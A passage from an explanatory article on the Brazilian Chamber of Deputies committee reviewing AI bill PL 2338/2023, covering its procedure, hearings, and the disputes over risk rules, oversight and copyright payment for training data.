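# Brazil's Chamber of Deputies Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence

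## What is the committee, and whom has it heard?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a temporary committee of the Chamber of Deputies (*Câmara dos Deputados*), the lower house of Brazil's National Congress. Its job is to give an opinion on a single bill, PL (*projeto de lei*) 2338/2023, which would set general rules for developing and using AI in Brazil. The Senate, the upper house, passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created the committee in April 2025. Luísa Canziani chairs it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur, the deputy who writes the opinion and may propose a new version of the bill. From June to November 2025 the committee heard companies, officials, researchers and campaigners. Ribeiro's opinion was due that November, but on 9 June 2026 Motta said that Ribeiro was still writing it, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta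 descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026).

### The bill before it reached the Chamber

Congress was considering AI bills well before PL 2338/2023. The Chamber had passed PL 21/2020 and sent it to the Senate, where two bills by senators, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021, covered the same subject. In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, set up a commission of jurists to draft one text to replace all three, according to the Senado Federal record of its opening meeting. He turned the jurists' work into PL 2338/2023.

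A temporary Senate committee then took over. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) dates the committee's first meeting to 16 August 2023, with Carlos Viana as chair, Marcos Pontes as vice-chair and Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Almost sixteen months later, on 5 December 2024, the committee approved Gomes's substitute text, a full replacement draft, after senators had filed nearly 200 amendments. They filed another 45 for the plenary and withdrew 14, and Gomes rejected the other 31.

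The Senate plenary passed the bill on 10 December. The vote was symbolic, meaning that the Senate kept no formal record of individual votes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. The number of senators in favour is therefore unknown. A few senators declared themselves against, so accounts that call the vote unanimous are wrong. Congresso em Foco named three at the time, while the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

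The Senate shelved seven other bills in the same decision, including the Chamber's own PL 21/2020. Under Brazil's constitution, a bill that the second house amends returns to the house where it began, which decides whether to keep the changes. Had the Senate amended PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have made that decision. Because the Senate passed its own bill instead, the Senate will decide whether to keep any changes the special committee makes.

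The version that reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (the "Senate text") sorts AI systems by risk. It would ban uses of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, subliminal manipulation of behaviour and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition in public places. "High-risk" uses would stay legal under stricter duties, including an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights. Brasil de Fato, a news outlet, gives self-driving vehicles, water and power supply, entrance examinations and health care as examples of high-risk uses. A new national system, the SIA, would oversee AI, with the data protection authority (ANPD) coordinating other public bodies. Developers would have to pay rights holders for protected works they use to train their models.

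### How a special committee works

A bill in the Chamber normally passes through each standing committee whose subject it touches. If more than four of them would have to judge its merits, the Chamber's president may create a special committee to replace them. The Chamber's internal rules (Câmara dos Deputados, 1989), amended many times since, set out this procedure. A special committee examines whether the bill is constitutional, fits the budget and is a good idea. It can recommend that the Chamber adopt the bill, reject it, amend it or replace it with a substitute text. It must also address every attached bill, meaning any other bill on the same subject that is considered together with the main one. Decisions require a majority of the members present, and more than half of the committee must be present. In a tie, the rapporteur's vote prevails.

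Reports differ on how long the committee has. Congresso em Foco (2025) gave the general term for special committees as 40 plenary sessions, which the Chamber can extend. A company blog post, Brownpipe's *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação da inteligência artificial*, said the committee has ten sessions because the bill has priority status. The rules allow ten sessions for priority bills and 40 for ordinary ones, so ten is correct if Brownpipe is right about the bill's status. The rapporteur would then have five sessions, plus a possible extension.

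In practice the committee disregarded this limit and gave Ribeiro six months in its own timetable. A bill survives a missed deadline, but the chair is supposed to take it over or appoint a new rapporteur, and the Chamber's president may send it to the plenary without an opinion. Ribeiro has kept the job regardless. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as rapporteur on 25 August 2026, during an election campaign. The firmer limit is 31 January 2027, when the current legislature ends and its temporary committees dissolve.

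After the committee, the bill goes to the plenary. Committees can pass many bills on their own authority, but not Senate bills that the plenary of either house has already approved, so all the deputies will have to vote on this one. If they pass the Senate text unchanged, it goes to the president of the Republic to sign or veto. If they change it, it returns to the Senate first.

### Members and officers

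Motta ordered the committee's creation on 4 April 2025. His act, Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provides for 33 full members and 33 substitutes, plus one more of each from the parties too small to earn a seat, which rotate. This is why Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025) reported 34 members. A second act, dated 29 April, filled 30 of the 34 seats.

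The Liberal Party, the main party of the right, had six of the 30 members. President Lula's Workers' Party and União Brasil had four each, the Progressistas, Republicanos and PSD had three each, and seven other parties had one each. The left, including the Workers' Party and its smaller allies, had about seven members, and the Liberal Party and Novo, a free-market party, together had seven. The other sixteen belonged to parties of the centre and centre-right, and neither side could get an opinion approved without their support. The chair, Canziani (PSD, Paraná), and the rapporteur, Ribeiro (Progressistas, Paraíba), both come from this middle group.

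The committee held its first meeting on 20 May and elected Canziani unanimously. According to Brownpipe, the first, second and third vice-chairs are Adriana Ventura of Novo, Reginaldo Lopes of the Workers' Party and Gustavo Gayer of the Liberal Party. The April list has Ventura as a substitute, and substitutes cannot hold these posts, so presumably Novo gave her its full seat before the vote.

Formally, the members elect their chair, who then picks the rapporteur. But Congresso em Foco reported both names two weeks before the committee first met, and said that Motta himself had chosen Ribeiro. Ribeiro had been the rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform, which also affected nearly every sector of the economy. Canziani had already announced a change of approach in an interview on 7 May, Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), promising a more technical,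 plural and segmented debate that would bring in developers and business.

### Hearings and seminars

The committee settled its timetable on 27 May. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out four phases: ten public hearings from June to September, seminars from September to November, Ribeiro's opinion by 25 November, and debate and a vote before the end of December. The hearings were to cover definitions and regulatory models, fundamental rights, the structure of oversight, national competitiveness, infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), generative AI and copyright, and AI in public services. The plan listed guests from civil society, government, academia and business for nearly every hearing.

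Deputies propose guests by filing requests for hearings that name the people they want. A list of requests that Câmara dos Deputados (2025) printed on 28 May shows how differently they saw the subject. One request was for a hearing on competitiveness with the National Confederation of Industry, an AI trade association, the central bank, the OECD and the export agency. Another was for four hearings made up largely of researchers and activists, several of whom later spoke, including the computer scientist Nina da Hora and the data protection lawyer Bruno Bioni. By September, requests were numbered up to at least 119. The committee could not have satisfied them all, so it grouped the nominees into panels.

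The timetable slipped a little. The hearing on oversight moved from 15 July to 6 August, some themes got an extra session, and the last hearing took place on 30 September. Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the transcript for 10 September, records a typical hearing. Seven guests had up to ten minutes each, and deputies had three minutes each for questions. João Brant, who ran digital policy in the presidency's communications office, asked for stronger provisions against criminal deepfakes. The national federation of journalists and Reporters Without Borders spoke next. The Reporters Without Borders speaker thanked one deputy, Orlando Silva, for requesting the hearing and including the organisation, which illustrates how a group can come to be invited.

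Regional seminars began on 10 October. At the first, Canziani explained that the seminars, unlike the hearings, would look at success stories of AI use in Brazil. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025) summarised for the committee the seminar held in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before Ribeiro's opinion was due. Only one of the eight speakers on the main panel, from IBM, represented a company. The others included representatives of a municipal workers' federation and a digital rights coalition, a labour lawyer and university researchers. They talked about lost jobs, racial bias in algorithms and the water and electricity that data centres consume, rather than success stories. Julio Araújo, a linguist, objected that the bill's central phrase, the "centrality of the human person", does not specify which people it means. The plan also provided for an international seminar,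 with possible guests from the European Union, the United States, China, India and other countries.

### Who got to speak

*Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) is the best evidence on the hearings. It is a study by Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça of Data Privacy Brasil, a research and teaching organisation. Their team followed the meetings from 20 May to 30 September, summarised each speech, and from July checked its notes against the official minutes. It sorted every guest into one of four sectors by the affiliation on the attendance list. The study covers twelve meetings, but its percentages are based on eleven, because the first, on 27 May, only settled the work plan and had no outside guests.

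| Date (2025) | Theme | Government | Private sector | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 17 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 28.6% | 42.8% | 28.6% | – |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 14.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 6 August | Structure of oversight | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | – |
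| 12 August | National competitiveness | 33.3% | 66.7% | – | – |
| 19 August | Infrastructure and sandbox | 25% | 50% | – | 25% |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and sandbox | 16.7% | 33.3% | – | 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | – | 20% | 80% | – |
| 16 September | Public services, critical infrastructure | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
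| 30 September | Public services, critical infrastructure | 42.8% | 28.5% | – | 28.5% |

Rodrigues and colleagues put the private sector's share over the whole cycle at 33.1%, government's at 27.7%, civil society's at 21.6% and the technical and scientific community's at 15%. The 15% looks like a slip, because the four shares add up to only 97.4%. The first three are simple averages of the columns above, and the same average for the last column is 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%. Averaging also gives a hearing with five guests as much weight as one with eight. Of the 71 people named in the study's hearing-by-hearing lists, 24 were from the private sector (34%), 21 from government (30%) and 14 from civil society (20%), and 12 were researchers (17%), which leaves the four groups in the same order.

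The averages hide how much the mix of guests changed from week to week. On 6 August, when the subject was who should oversee AI, four of the seven guests were officials from bodies that would share the work: the central bank, the telecoms regulator Anatel, the ANPD and the justice ministry. The hearing of 12 August is harder to explain by its theme. Four of the six guests came from the private sector and two from government, with nobody from civil society or academia, although the work plan had listed both. The plan had also included a discussion with startups, but all four private-sector guests represented business associations. Civil society was also absent from the two infrastructure hearings and the last hearing in September. Six of the fourteen civil society speakers appeared at the two copyright sessions.

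It is hard to say who counts as civil society. Both civil-society guests on 2 September spoke for industries, Paulo Rosa for the record companies and Dante Cid for book publishers. The study lists Marcos Ferrari, who represented the telecoms operators' association, under civil society in the table for 16 September but under the private sector in its general list. Counting all three as private sector would raise that sector's share of the 71 speakers to 38% and lower civil society's to about 15%. Including the 10 September hearing, which is missing from the tables, would raise civil society's share, because at least two of its seven guests came from civil society. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two sectors is unclear, and say they did not try to judge whether each group represents those it claims to represent.

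The attendance list doesn't measure influence. Every guest had ten minutes, however closely members listened, and two speakers from the same sector may want opposite things. The list also omits what happens outside the hearings. At the Fortaleza seminar, José Vital, from an institute that campaigns for social rights in AI policy, accused technology companies of using members of Congress to push those rights out of the bill. If he is right, the companies did this outside the hearings. Comparing the speakers' proposals with Ribeiro's opinion would be a better test, but the study leaves this until the committee has published the opinion.

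The study compared proposals from the hearings with the Senate's final report and identified three that the Senate had not explored in depth: AI policies run by individual states, with Piauí as the example; shared public computing for startups and small firms; and bioethics committees for digital health, modeled on Brazil's existing research ethics committees.

### Open hearings, an unseen draft

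Rodrigues and colleagues praise the committee for a transparent and well-documented process, but warn that the private sector's lead over academia and civil society could tilt the agenda towards companies. The praise for the documentation is deserved, since the Chamber published video and transcripts, and its legislative consultants wrote summaries, such as the one by Carneiro and Fernandes for the hearing of 16 September.

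Two months after the study, on 10 December 2025, the Rights on the Net Coalition, an alliance of digital rights groups, published a letter with 49 signatories that sounds much less satisfied. Data Privacy Brasil signed it, which does not formally contradict its study because the study disclaims any institutional position. The letter, which circulated more widely as Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025), urges Ribeiro to release the text of his report and allow time for analysis before a vote. It calls civil society's opportunities to take part "extremely limited" and asks for equal, or at least balanced, numbers from each sector.

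As evidence, the signatories cite the 10 June hearing, which had one woman, one member of a civil-society organisation and no Black or Indigenous guests. The study counts two civil-society speakers that day: Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil itself, and a guest from the Brazilian Computer Society. The counts probably differ because the Society could equally be called a scientific body.

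The two documents are compatible on transparency because they concern different stages of the work. Anyone could watch the hearings and read the guests' proposals, but outsiders could not see what Ribeiro was doing with them. The work plan's deadline for his opinion had passed two weeks before the date of the letter. The signatories wanted to know what he would change in the Senate text while they could still respond.

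## Which changes are sought to the rules on risk, oversight and innovation?

The Senate text was already a compromise when it reached the Chamber committee. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that when Gomes presented the version that the Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024, he stressed its support from the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and the Rights on the Net Coalition. Brasil de Fato reported resistance that week from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta. Many of the changes now sought would reopen compromises that the senators had made.

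### Definitions and self-assessment

Article 4 of the Senate text (National Congress, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so a company's duties depend mostly on the risk class of its product.

Data Privacy Brasil proposed amendments to the committee in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). They would keep the bill's definition of an AI system but add one for "vulnerable group", which the bill uses but doesn't define. They would also narrow article 1's exemption for national defence, so that military systems would still have to respect due process and the law's principles.

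The larger dispute is over who has to work out a system's risk class. Pacheco's original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required a preliminary assessment of every system before it went on sale. Under Article 12 of the Senate text, a company "may" carry one out, and is offered benefits such as faster certification if it does. In *Complementação de Voto*, his written reasons for the committee version, Gomes defended the change as a way to respect economic freedom.

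The Rights on the Net Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede) wants the assessment to be mandatory again. Its paper for the deputies, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), argues that this would not hold back innovation, because article 1 already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Regulators could simplify or waive the assessment for startups and small firms. The duties on high-risk systems apply whether or not a company has done the assessment, so the coalition's change would mainly affect companies that would otherwise not check whether their systems are high-risk.

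### Prohibited uses and facial recognition

Article 13 bans excessive-risk uses, but several of the bans apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" causing the harm, including the ban on systems that help to create child sexual abuse material. The coalition wants to delete those words, because intent is hard to prove and a tool made for another purpose would escape the ban. The current wording does leave this gap, although the article also requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses. But deleting the words could outlaw many image generators, because they can produce such material if their safeguards fail.

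On facial recognition, the committee faces demands in opposite directions. Article 13 makes four exceptions to its ban on live biometric identification in public places:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, where there is reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other means of proof
- searches for victims and missing persons, or serious and imminent threats to life
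- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
- the recapture of fugitives and the execution of arrest warrants and other court orders

Pacheco's original bill was stricter. It allowed police use only under a specific federal law and with judicial authorisation in every case, with no exception for arrest warrants.

Ribeiro nevertheless called the Senate's version "too restrictive" and said that limits would affect essential sectors such as public security. However, Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* states that the exceptions already cover every current use in policing and criminal prosecution. If so, the police would lose little under the Senate text, and Ribeiro could mainly loosen the conditions, such as the requirement for a judge's authorisation.

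The coalition wants a complete ban on live facial recognition for public security. It argues that errors affect Black Brazilians most, and cites press reports of false matches, including a man wrongly detained at a stadium. It also complains that the exceptions to the Senate's ban have no risk class and no governance rules. It is right about the risk class, since the original bill listed biometric identification as high risk and article 14 of the Senate text doesn't. But its claim about governance rules goes too far, because article 23 requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification. The coalition's own wording is also flawed, because it bans live identification "for public security purposes", which, read literally, would lift the Senate's ban on other uses, such as tracking shoppers.

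The Chamber has sent the Senate a separate bill on the use of facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The Senate registered it on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). If both bills pass, Congress will have to make their rules consistent.

### The high-risk list

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses and limits many of them with conditions. A medical system, for example, counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. The coalition wants to move two uses to the prohibited list: emotion recognition, and profiling people to predict crimes. The Senate text appears to contradict itself on profiling. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to judge their risk of offending, while article 14 classes profiling individuals to predict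 offences as high-risk but allows authorities to do it.

The coalition also wants to restore credit scoring, which was in Pacheco's original list, because biased scores can wrongly deny people loans.

The coalition's most contentious request concerns the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. An earlier Senate draft classed them as high risk, but Gomes removed them from that category in December 2024 after amendments from three senators. He called the provision too generic and said the bill must never threaten freedom of expression. One of the three, Marcos Rogério, had also proposed that only a specific law should regulate how content circulates online. The coalition answers that imposing duties on a recommendation system is not the same as regulating platforms. Its version would cover only large-scale systems that aim to maximise engagement and pose relevant risks to rights.

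Gomes also rejected a narrower proposal from Senator Rogério Carvalho to list only systems that distribute content to children or affect their rights. Gomes replied that article 13 already protected minors by banning systems for making sexual abuse material, but Carvalho's proposal addressed a different harm.

The omission could still be reversed, because Article 15 lets the SIA add uses to the list if they meet at least one of ten criteria, including harm to children's development. Gomes wanted the list open so that companies with unlisted but equally risky products would not gain an unfair advantage. He had also kept the criterion that best fitted social media, which covered risks to "information integrity", freedom of expression and the democratic process. He dropped it before the plenary vote at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported.

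### General-purpose models

The rest of the bill regulates uses of AI. Articles 29 to 33 regulate general-purpose and generative systems before anyone has settled on a use. Their developers must carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for everyone else, a difference that DataGuidance, a legal news service, picked out when the Senate committee voted. If the assessment finds "systemic risk", article 30 adds further duties. The developer must:

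- document its tests and the risks it could not remove
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data
- reduce energy use
- give technical documentation to the companies that build on the system

These duties also apply to open-source systems. Article 33 lets the ANPD, working with the other regulators, simplify or waive them.

Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira tried to limit these duties to systems classed as high risk. The argument for regulating applications is that the same model can be used to write a birthday card or reject a loan, and only the second use can seriously harm someone's rights. The argument for regulating models is that a small company that builds a loan product on someone else's model can't inspect how the developer trained or tested it, so neither it nor anyone else further down the chain can supply that information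 if the developer has no duty to record it.

Gomes rejected the amendments, saying the text already limited the governance duties to systems with systemic risk. That answers the complaint only in part, because article 4 defines systemic risk loosely, as potential adverse effects with a "significant impact" on individual and social rights, and sets no threshold for computing power or number of users. The developer makes the first judgement itself, but could not be sure in advance whether its model met the definition.

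Data Privacy Brasil proposes amending article 5 to give everyone the right to refuse the use of their personal data for AI training. It points out that companies including X, LinkedIn and Meta have begun to train AI on their users' data by default, and that the existing right to object under data protection law has had little effect.

### Who would oversee AI

The Senate first considered a single central authority. Zanatta and Rielli explain that it dropped that idea in mid-2024 in favour of a system that uses the existing regulators. Businesses had wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new state agency.

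The ANPD would coordinate the SIA and issue general rules under articles 45 to 48. Bodies such as the central bank and the telecoms agency Anatel would regulate AI in their own sectors and would not be subordinate to the ANPD. Where a sector has no regulator, article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator", with full powers to make rules, inspect and punish. The system would also include two advisory bodies, a council for cooperation between regulators (Cria) and a committee of experts (Cecia).

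In its May 2024 proposals, the ANPD had asked for the lead role, arguing that AI needs central coordination because it crosses sector boundaries, and that the ANPD's existing mandate made it the most suitable body to lead (ANPD, 2024).

The alternatives are a new regulator or a larger role for Anatel. A new regulator could recruit AI specialists, but setting it up would take time and money and would revive the objection about concentrated power. Anatel is an established agency with technical staff, but its field is telecommunications, which has little to do with hiring or medical diagnosis. The ANPD has a similar weakness, since some AI risks, such as a failure in the water supply, may involve no personal data.

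Opponents of the ANPD's role focused on article 47, which Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete as an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept the article and clarified that the ANPD acts only where no sector regulator exists. Data Privacy Brasil, by contrast, wants to remove the sector regulators' power to write their own rules on how to carry out impact assessments. Article 25 supports its case because one paragraph requires the ANPD to set the criteria and frequency of updates, and the next gives the sector regulators much the same task. In a November legal opinion, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) also asks how the ANPD's residual power fits with its power to set parameters that the sector regulators must follow.

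Business had also sought seats in the SIA. Laércio Oliveira proposed three for employers' confederations, but Gomes refused because the SIA coordinates public bodies and is not a forum for representing interests.

In December 2025 the government sent Congress a complementary bill on the oversight system. It did so because, under article 61 of Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that create federal administrative bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The Senate tried to avoid the problem in article 45 of PL 2338/2023, which says the executive is "authorised" to establish the SIA. But the same article names the ANPD as coordinator, and articles 53 and 54 create Cria and Cecia. Under Supreme Court case law, the president's signature does not cure this defect, so a court could strike down those provisions even after the bill became law. A bill from the president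 removes that risk, but Congress still has to make the two texts consistent.

### Sandboxes, startups and costs

Articles 55 to 57 require the regulators to promote time-limited sandboxes. Regulators may suspend their own rules for participants and must give startups, small firms and research institutions priority. Participants remain liable for any harm to third parties, which protects the public but means a small company must pay for any such harm its experiment causes.

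Article 67 requires sector regulators to set different criteria for startups and small firms that promote the national technology industry. It doesn't specify how much lighter their duties should be, so founders can't estimate the savings from the bill's current text. Fines under article 50 can reach 2% of the company's or its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation.

The coalition accepts lighter self-assessment for small firms but not lighter duties on high-risk products. It fears that large companies would let small ones develop such products under easier rules and then buy them. A regulator could address this by applying the full rules to a small firm from the day it is taken over, while keeping the easier rules for those that stay independent.

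Industry is open to some form of AI law. According to Zanatta and Rielli, much of the private sector in 2021 and 2022 wanted a statute of general principles without risk rules. By August 2025, the industry federation of Minas Gerais was arguing, in a study of the Senate text for companies (FIEMG, 2025), that the lack of a specific legal framework creates uncertainty and that clear regulation should promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights.

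In June 2026 Ribeiro asked for priority for a separate bill on incentives for data centres but declined to put those incentives in the AI bill, according to *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026). The Senate had made a similar choice when Gomes rejected duty-free zones for data centres, which he thought might hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

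### What the Senate removed for workers

Article 58 requires the regulators and the labour ministry to develop guidelines that reduce harm to workers, encourage training and support collective bargaining. It gives workers no right they could enforce in court. Earlier drafts also had provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes removed both in November 2024 at the CNI's request.

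Two senators from the Workers' Party, Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, then tried to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments. Marcos Rogério wanted to delete even the guidelines, which he considered excessive bureaucracy. Gomes rejected both proposals, saying that the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive branch should develop the subject.

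Article 14 classes systems that decide on dismissals or assess performance as high risk, so affected workers could still ask for human review under article 6. Pacheco's high-risk list included the distribution of tasks, but the Senate's does not. This omission matters to delivery riders and drivers, whose income depends on which jobs an algorithm offers them.

### A CV-screening system under the Senate text

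Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs and rejects the bottom half. The vendor built the software on another company's general-purpose model.

Article 14 lists screening job candidates as high risk. Systems are exempt if they do not influence the decision or if they perform only a "restricted procedural task". That might cover software that puts every CV into the same format, but not software that rejects people. Article 16 lets a vendor that disagrees with a high-risk classification petition the regulator, with a preliminary assessment attached.

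Article 18 then requires both companies to keep records, test the system and take steps against discriminatory bias. Article 25 also requires an algorithmic impact assessment, which sets out the risks and benefits to people's rights and the measures to reduce harm. The companies must complete it before the software goes on the market and update it afterwards. The bill divides this work according to each company's role, so the vendor would probably cover the design and the supermarket its own use. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

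A rejected applicant has the right to know that she was dealing with AI. She can demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The explanation is free and must come within a "reasonable" time, whereas Pacheco's bill had set 15 days, with one extension. Trade secrets may limit what she learns. If she sues and the system's workings make her case too hard to prove, article 37 requires the judge to shift the burden of proof to the other side.

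Retail has no regulator of its own, so the ANPD would probably supervise the supermarket under article 47, unless the government gave recruitment to the labour ministry. If a bank used the same software, the central bank might be in charge instead. Several of the proposed changes would alter the outcome:

| Change sought | Proposed by | Effect on this case |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory preliminary assessment | Coalizão Direitos na Rede | The vendor must work out the risk class before selling, though a regulator could excuse a startup |
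| Right to refuse the use of personal data for training | Data Privacy Brasil | The applicant can stop the vendor from training AI on her CV |
| No sector rules on how to assess impact | Data Privacy Brasil | The supermarket and the bank follow the same procedure |
| Deletion of article 47 | Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, in the Senate | The supermarket may have no AI regulator |
| General-purpose duties only for high-risk systems | Mecias de Jesus, Lucas and Oliveira, in the Senate | The model's developer may owe the vendor less documentation |

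### The EU and Latin America

Like the Senate text, the European Union's AI Act bans some uses and classes others, including recruitment, as high risk. It exempts narrow procedural tasks, but never systems that profile people, so the CV software's vendor would have less room to claim an exemption. The EU also classes credit scoring as high risk and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. It presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk if their training used more than a set amount of computation, a kind of threshold the Senate text lacks. Its exceptions for live facial recognition by police are narrower than Brazil's and normally require prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives Brazilian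 companies an argument for a long transition.

Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 mainly promotes AI, and the government added prohibited and high-risk categories by decree in 2025. El Salvador's 2025 law is mainly meant to attract investment. It also created a national AI agency, an option that Brazil's senators abandoned.

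## Should AI developers pay for the works they train on?

Brazil's constitution gives authors the exclusive right to use, publish and reproduce their works, as the culture ministry's copyright office, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais (2025), reminded the committee in *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*. The 1998 copyright law requires the author's permission for each kind of use and has no exception for training AI. Under Articles 62 to 66 of the Senate text, developers would have to disclose the protected works they use, and most would have to pay for them.

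### Articles 62 to 66

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reprints the five articles in full. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used on an easily accessible website. The duty covers every stage from mining (the automated collection and analysis of text and data) to training, testing and "application". Developers may leave trade secrets out of the summary, and a later regulation would set the level of detail.

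Article 63 makes an exception for text and data mining by research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries. They must have lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose. They may use only what they need, without competing with the works' normal exploitation or harming the rights holders' economic interests. They must store their copies securely, keep them only as long as necessary and never display or share them. An institution with ties to a company that supplies AI systems loses the exception.

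Gomes's opinion of December 2024 still included journalism in this list, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, but the final Senate text omits it. News organisations want it restored because fact-checkers mine social media for phrases that often accompany false stories.

Article 64 lets rights holders refuse the use of their works in AI development, except where article 63 applies. If they refuse only after training, they can still claim damages.

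Article 65 requires payment for works used in mining, training or development. Rights holders can negotiate directly or through a collecting society (an association that licenses many people's works and shares out the money), or they can allow free use. The price must reflect the size of the company and how much the system's results compete with the original works. Only rights holders who live in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians an equivalent right, can claim payment.

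Article 66 requires AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect that person's personality rights under the Civil Code. This adds little to existing law, but it makes clear that the law applies to AI.

### A newspaper archive under the Senate text

Suppose a university mines a newspaper's digital archive to train a system that traces how reporters have covered floods. Later, a company trains a commercial chatbot on the same archive.

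| Article | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 62, disclosure | Publishes a summary of the works used | Publishes a summary, minus trade secrets |
| 63, exception | Needs no permission if it meets the conditions | Does not qualify |
| 64, refusal | The newspaper cannot refuse | The newspaper can refuse, and can claim damages for past training |
| 65, payment | Probably owes nothing | Owes a negotiated fee |
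| 66, image and voice | Respects the rights of people in photos and recordings | Has the same duty |

Article 64 expressly excludes the uses that article 63 allows, but article 65 has no such exclusion, so the newspaper could argue that the university must pay. In *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, Schirru proposes to close this gap by exempting research uses from the rest of the section.

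The university can't pass its copies to the company, because article 63 forbids sharing them. But the article has no specific rule for a university that trains a model under the exception and later sells it. The ban on commercial purposes should rule this out, though a university could say that it had no commercial purpose when it trained the model.

The company's fee would go to whoever holds the rights. If the reporters have transferred theirs to the newspaper, article 65 gives them no share.

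### Rights holders disagree about research

The committee held three hearings on generative AI and copyright, on 2, 9 and 10 September 2025. *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), published by the electronics industry association Abinee, lists Meta among those invited to the first. The rights holders wanted to keep the provisions on disclosure and payment but disagreed about the research exception.

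Dalton Morato of the ABDR, an association for reprographic rights, wants the committee to delete article 63 and keep the other four. His slides for 2 September, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* (2025), rely on the "three-step test" from the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. To comply with both treaties, an exception to copyright must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests.

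Morato argues that article 63 fails all three:

- It covers too many institutions and allows large-scale "automated use" of any kind, so it isn't limited to special cases.
- It would destroy the market for training licences in Brazil before that market could develop.
- It exposes works to plagiarism, with no control over what happens to them, and gives the institutions an unfair advantage.

The second and third points are weak. Article 63 excludes any use that competes with normal exploitation or harms rights holders' economic interests, and it regulates storage and bans display. Commercial developers, the most likely buyers of licences, would still need them. Morato has a better case on the first step, because the exception covers every type of work and "development of AI systems" is a broad purpose. But the European Union has had a mining exception for research organisations and cultural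 heritage institutions since 2019, so a list of eligible institutions is not unusual. The committee could also narrow the purpose without deleting the article.

EGEDA Brasil, which collects royalties for holders of audiovisual rights, takes nearly the opposite position. Its submission, which the copyright scholar Luca Schirru wrote, would keep article 63 and extend it to independent researchers. Universities would lose the exception only if an AI company held a majority stake or had decision-making power. Schirru cites a 2022 comparison of copyright laws in which Brazil's was among the most restrictive for research. He would also limit the other four articles to generative AI, since a system that detects tumours, for example, doesn't compete with film-makers.

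### Secrets, costs and training abroad

The Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, criticised the section article by article in its slides for 9 September, *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025). It argues that training is learning, not copying, so regulation should cover a system's outputs rather than its training data. However, a developer has to copy works into a dataset before a model can learn from them, and Brazil's copyright law counts even temporary electronic storage as reproduction, as Morato's slides point out. Sérgio Branco of the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS), who favours freer data mining, told the committee that he didn't know whether training uses the work or only data extracted from it.

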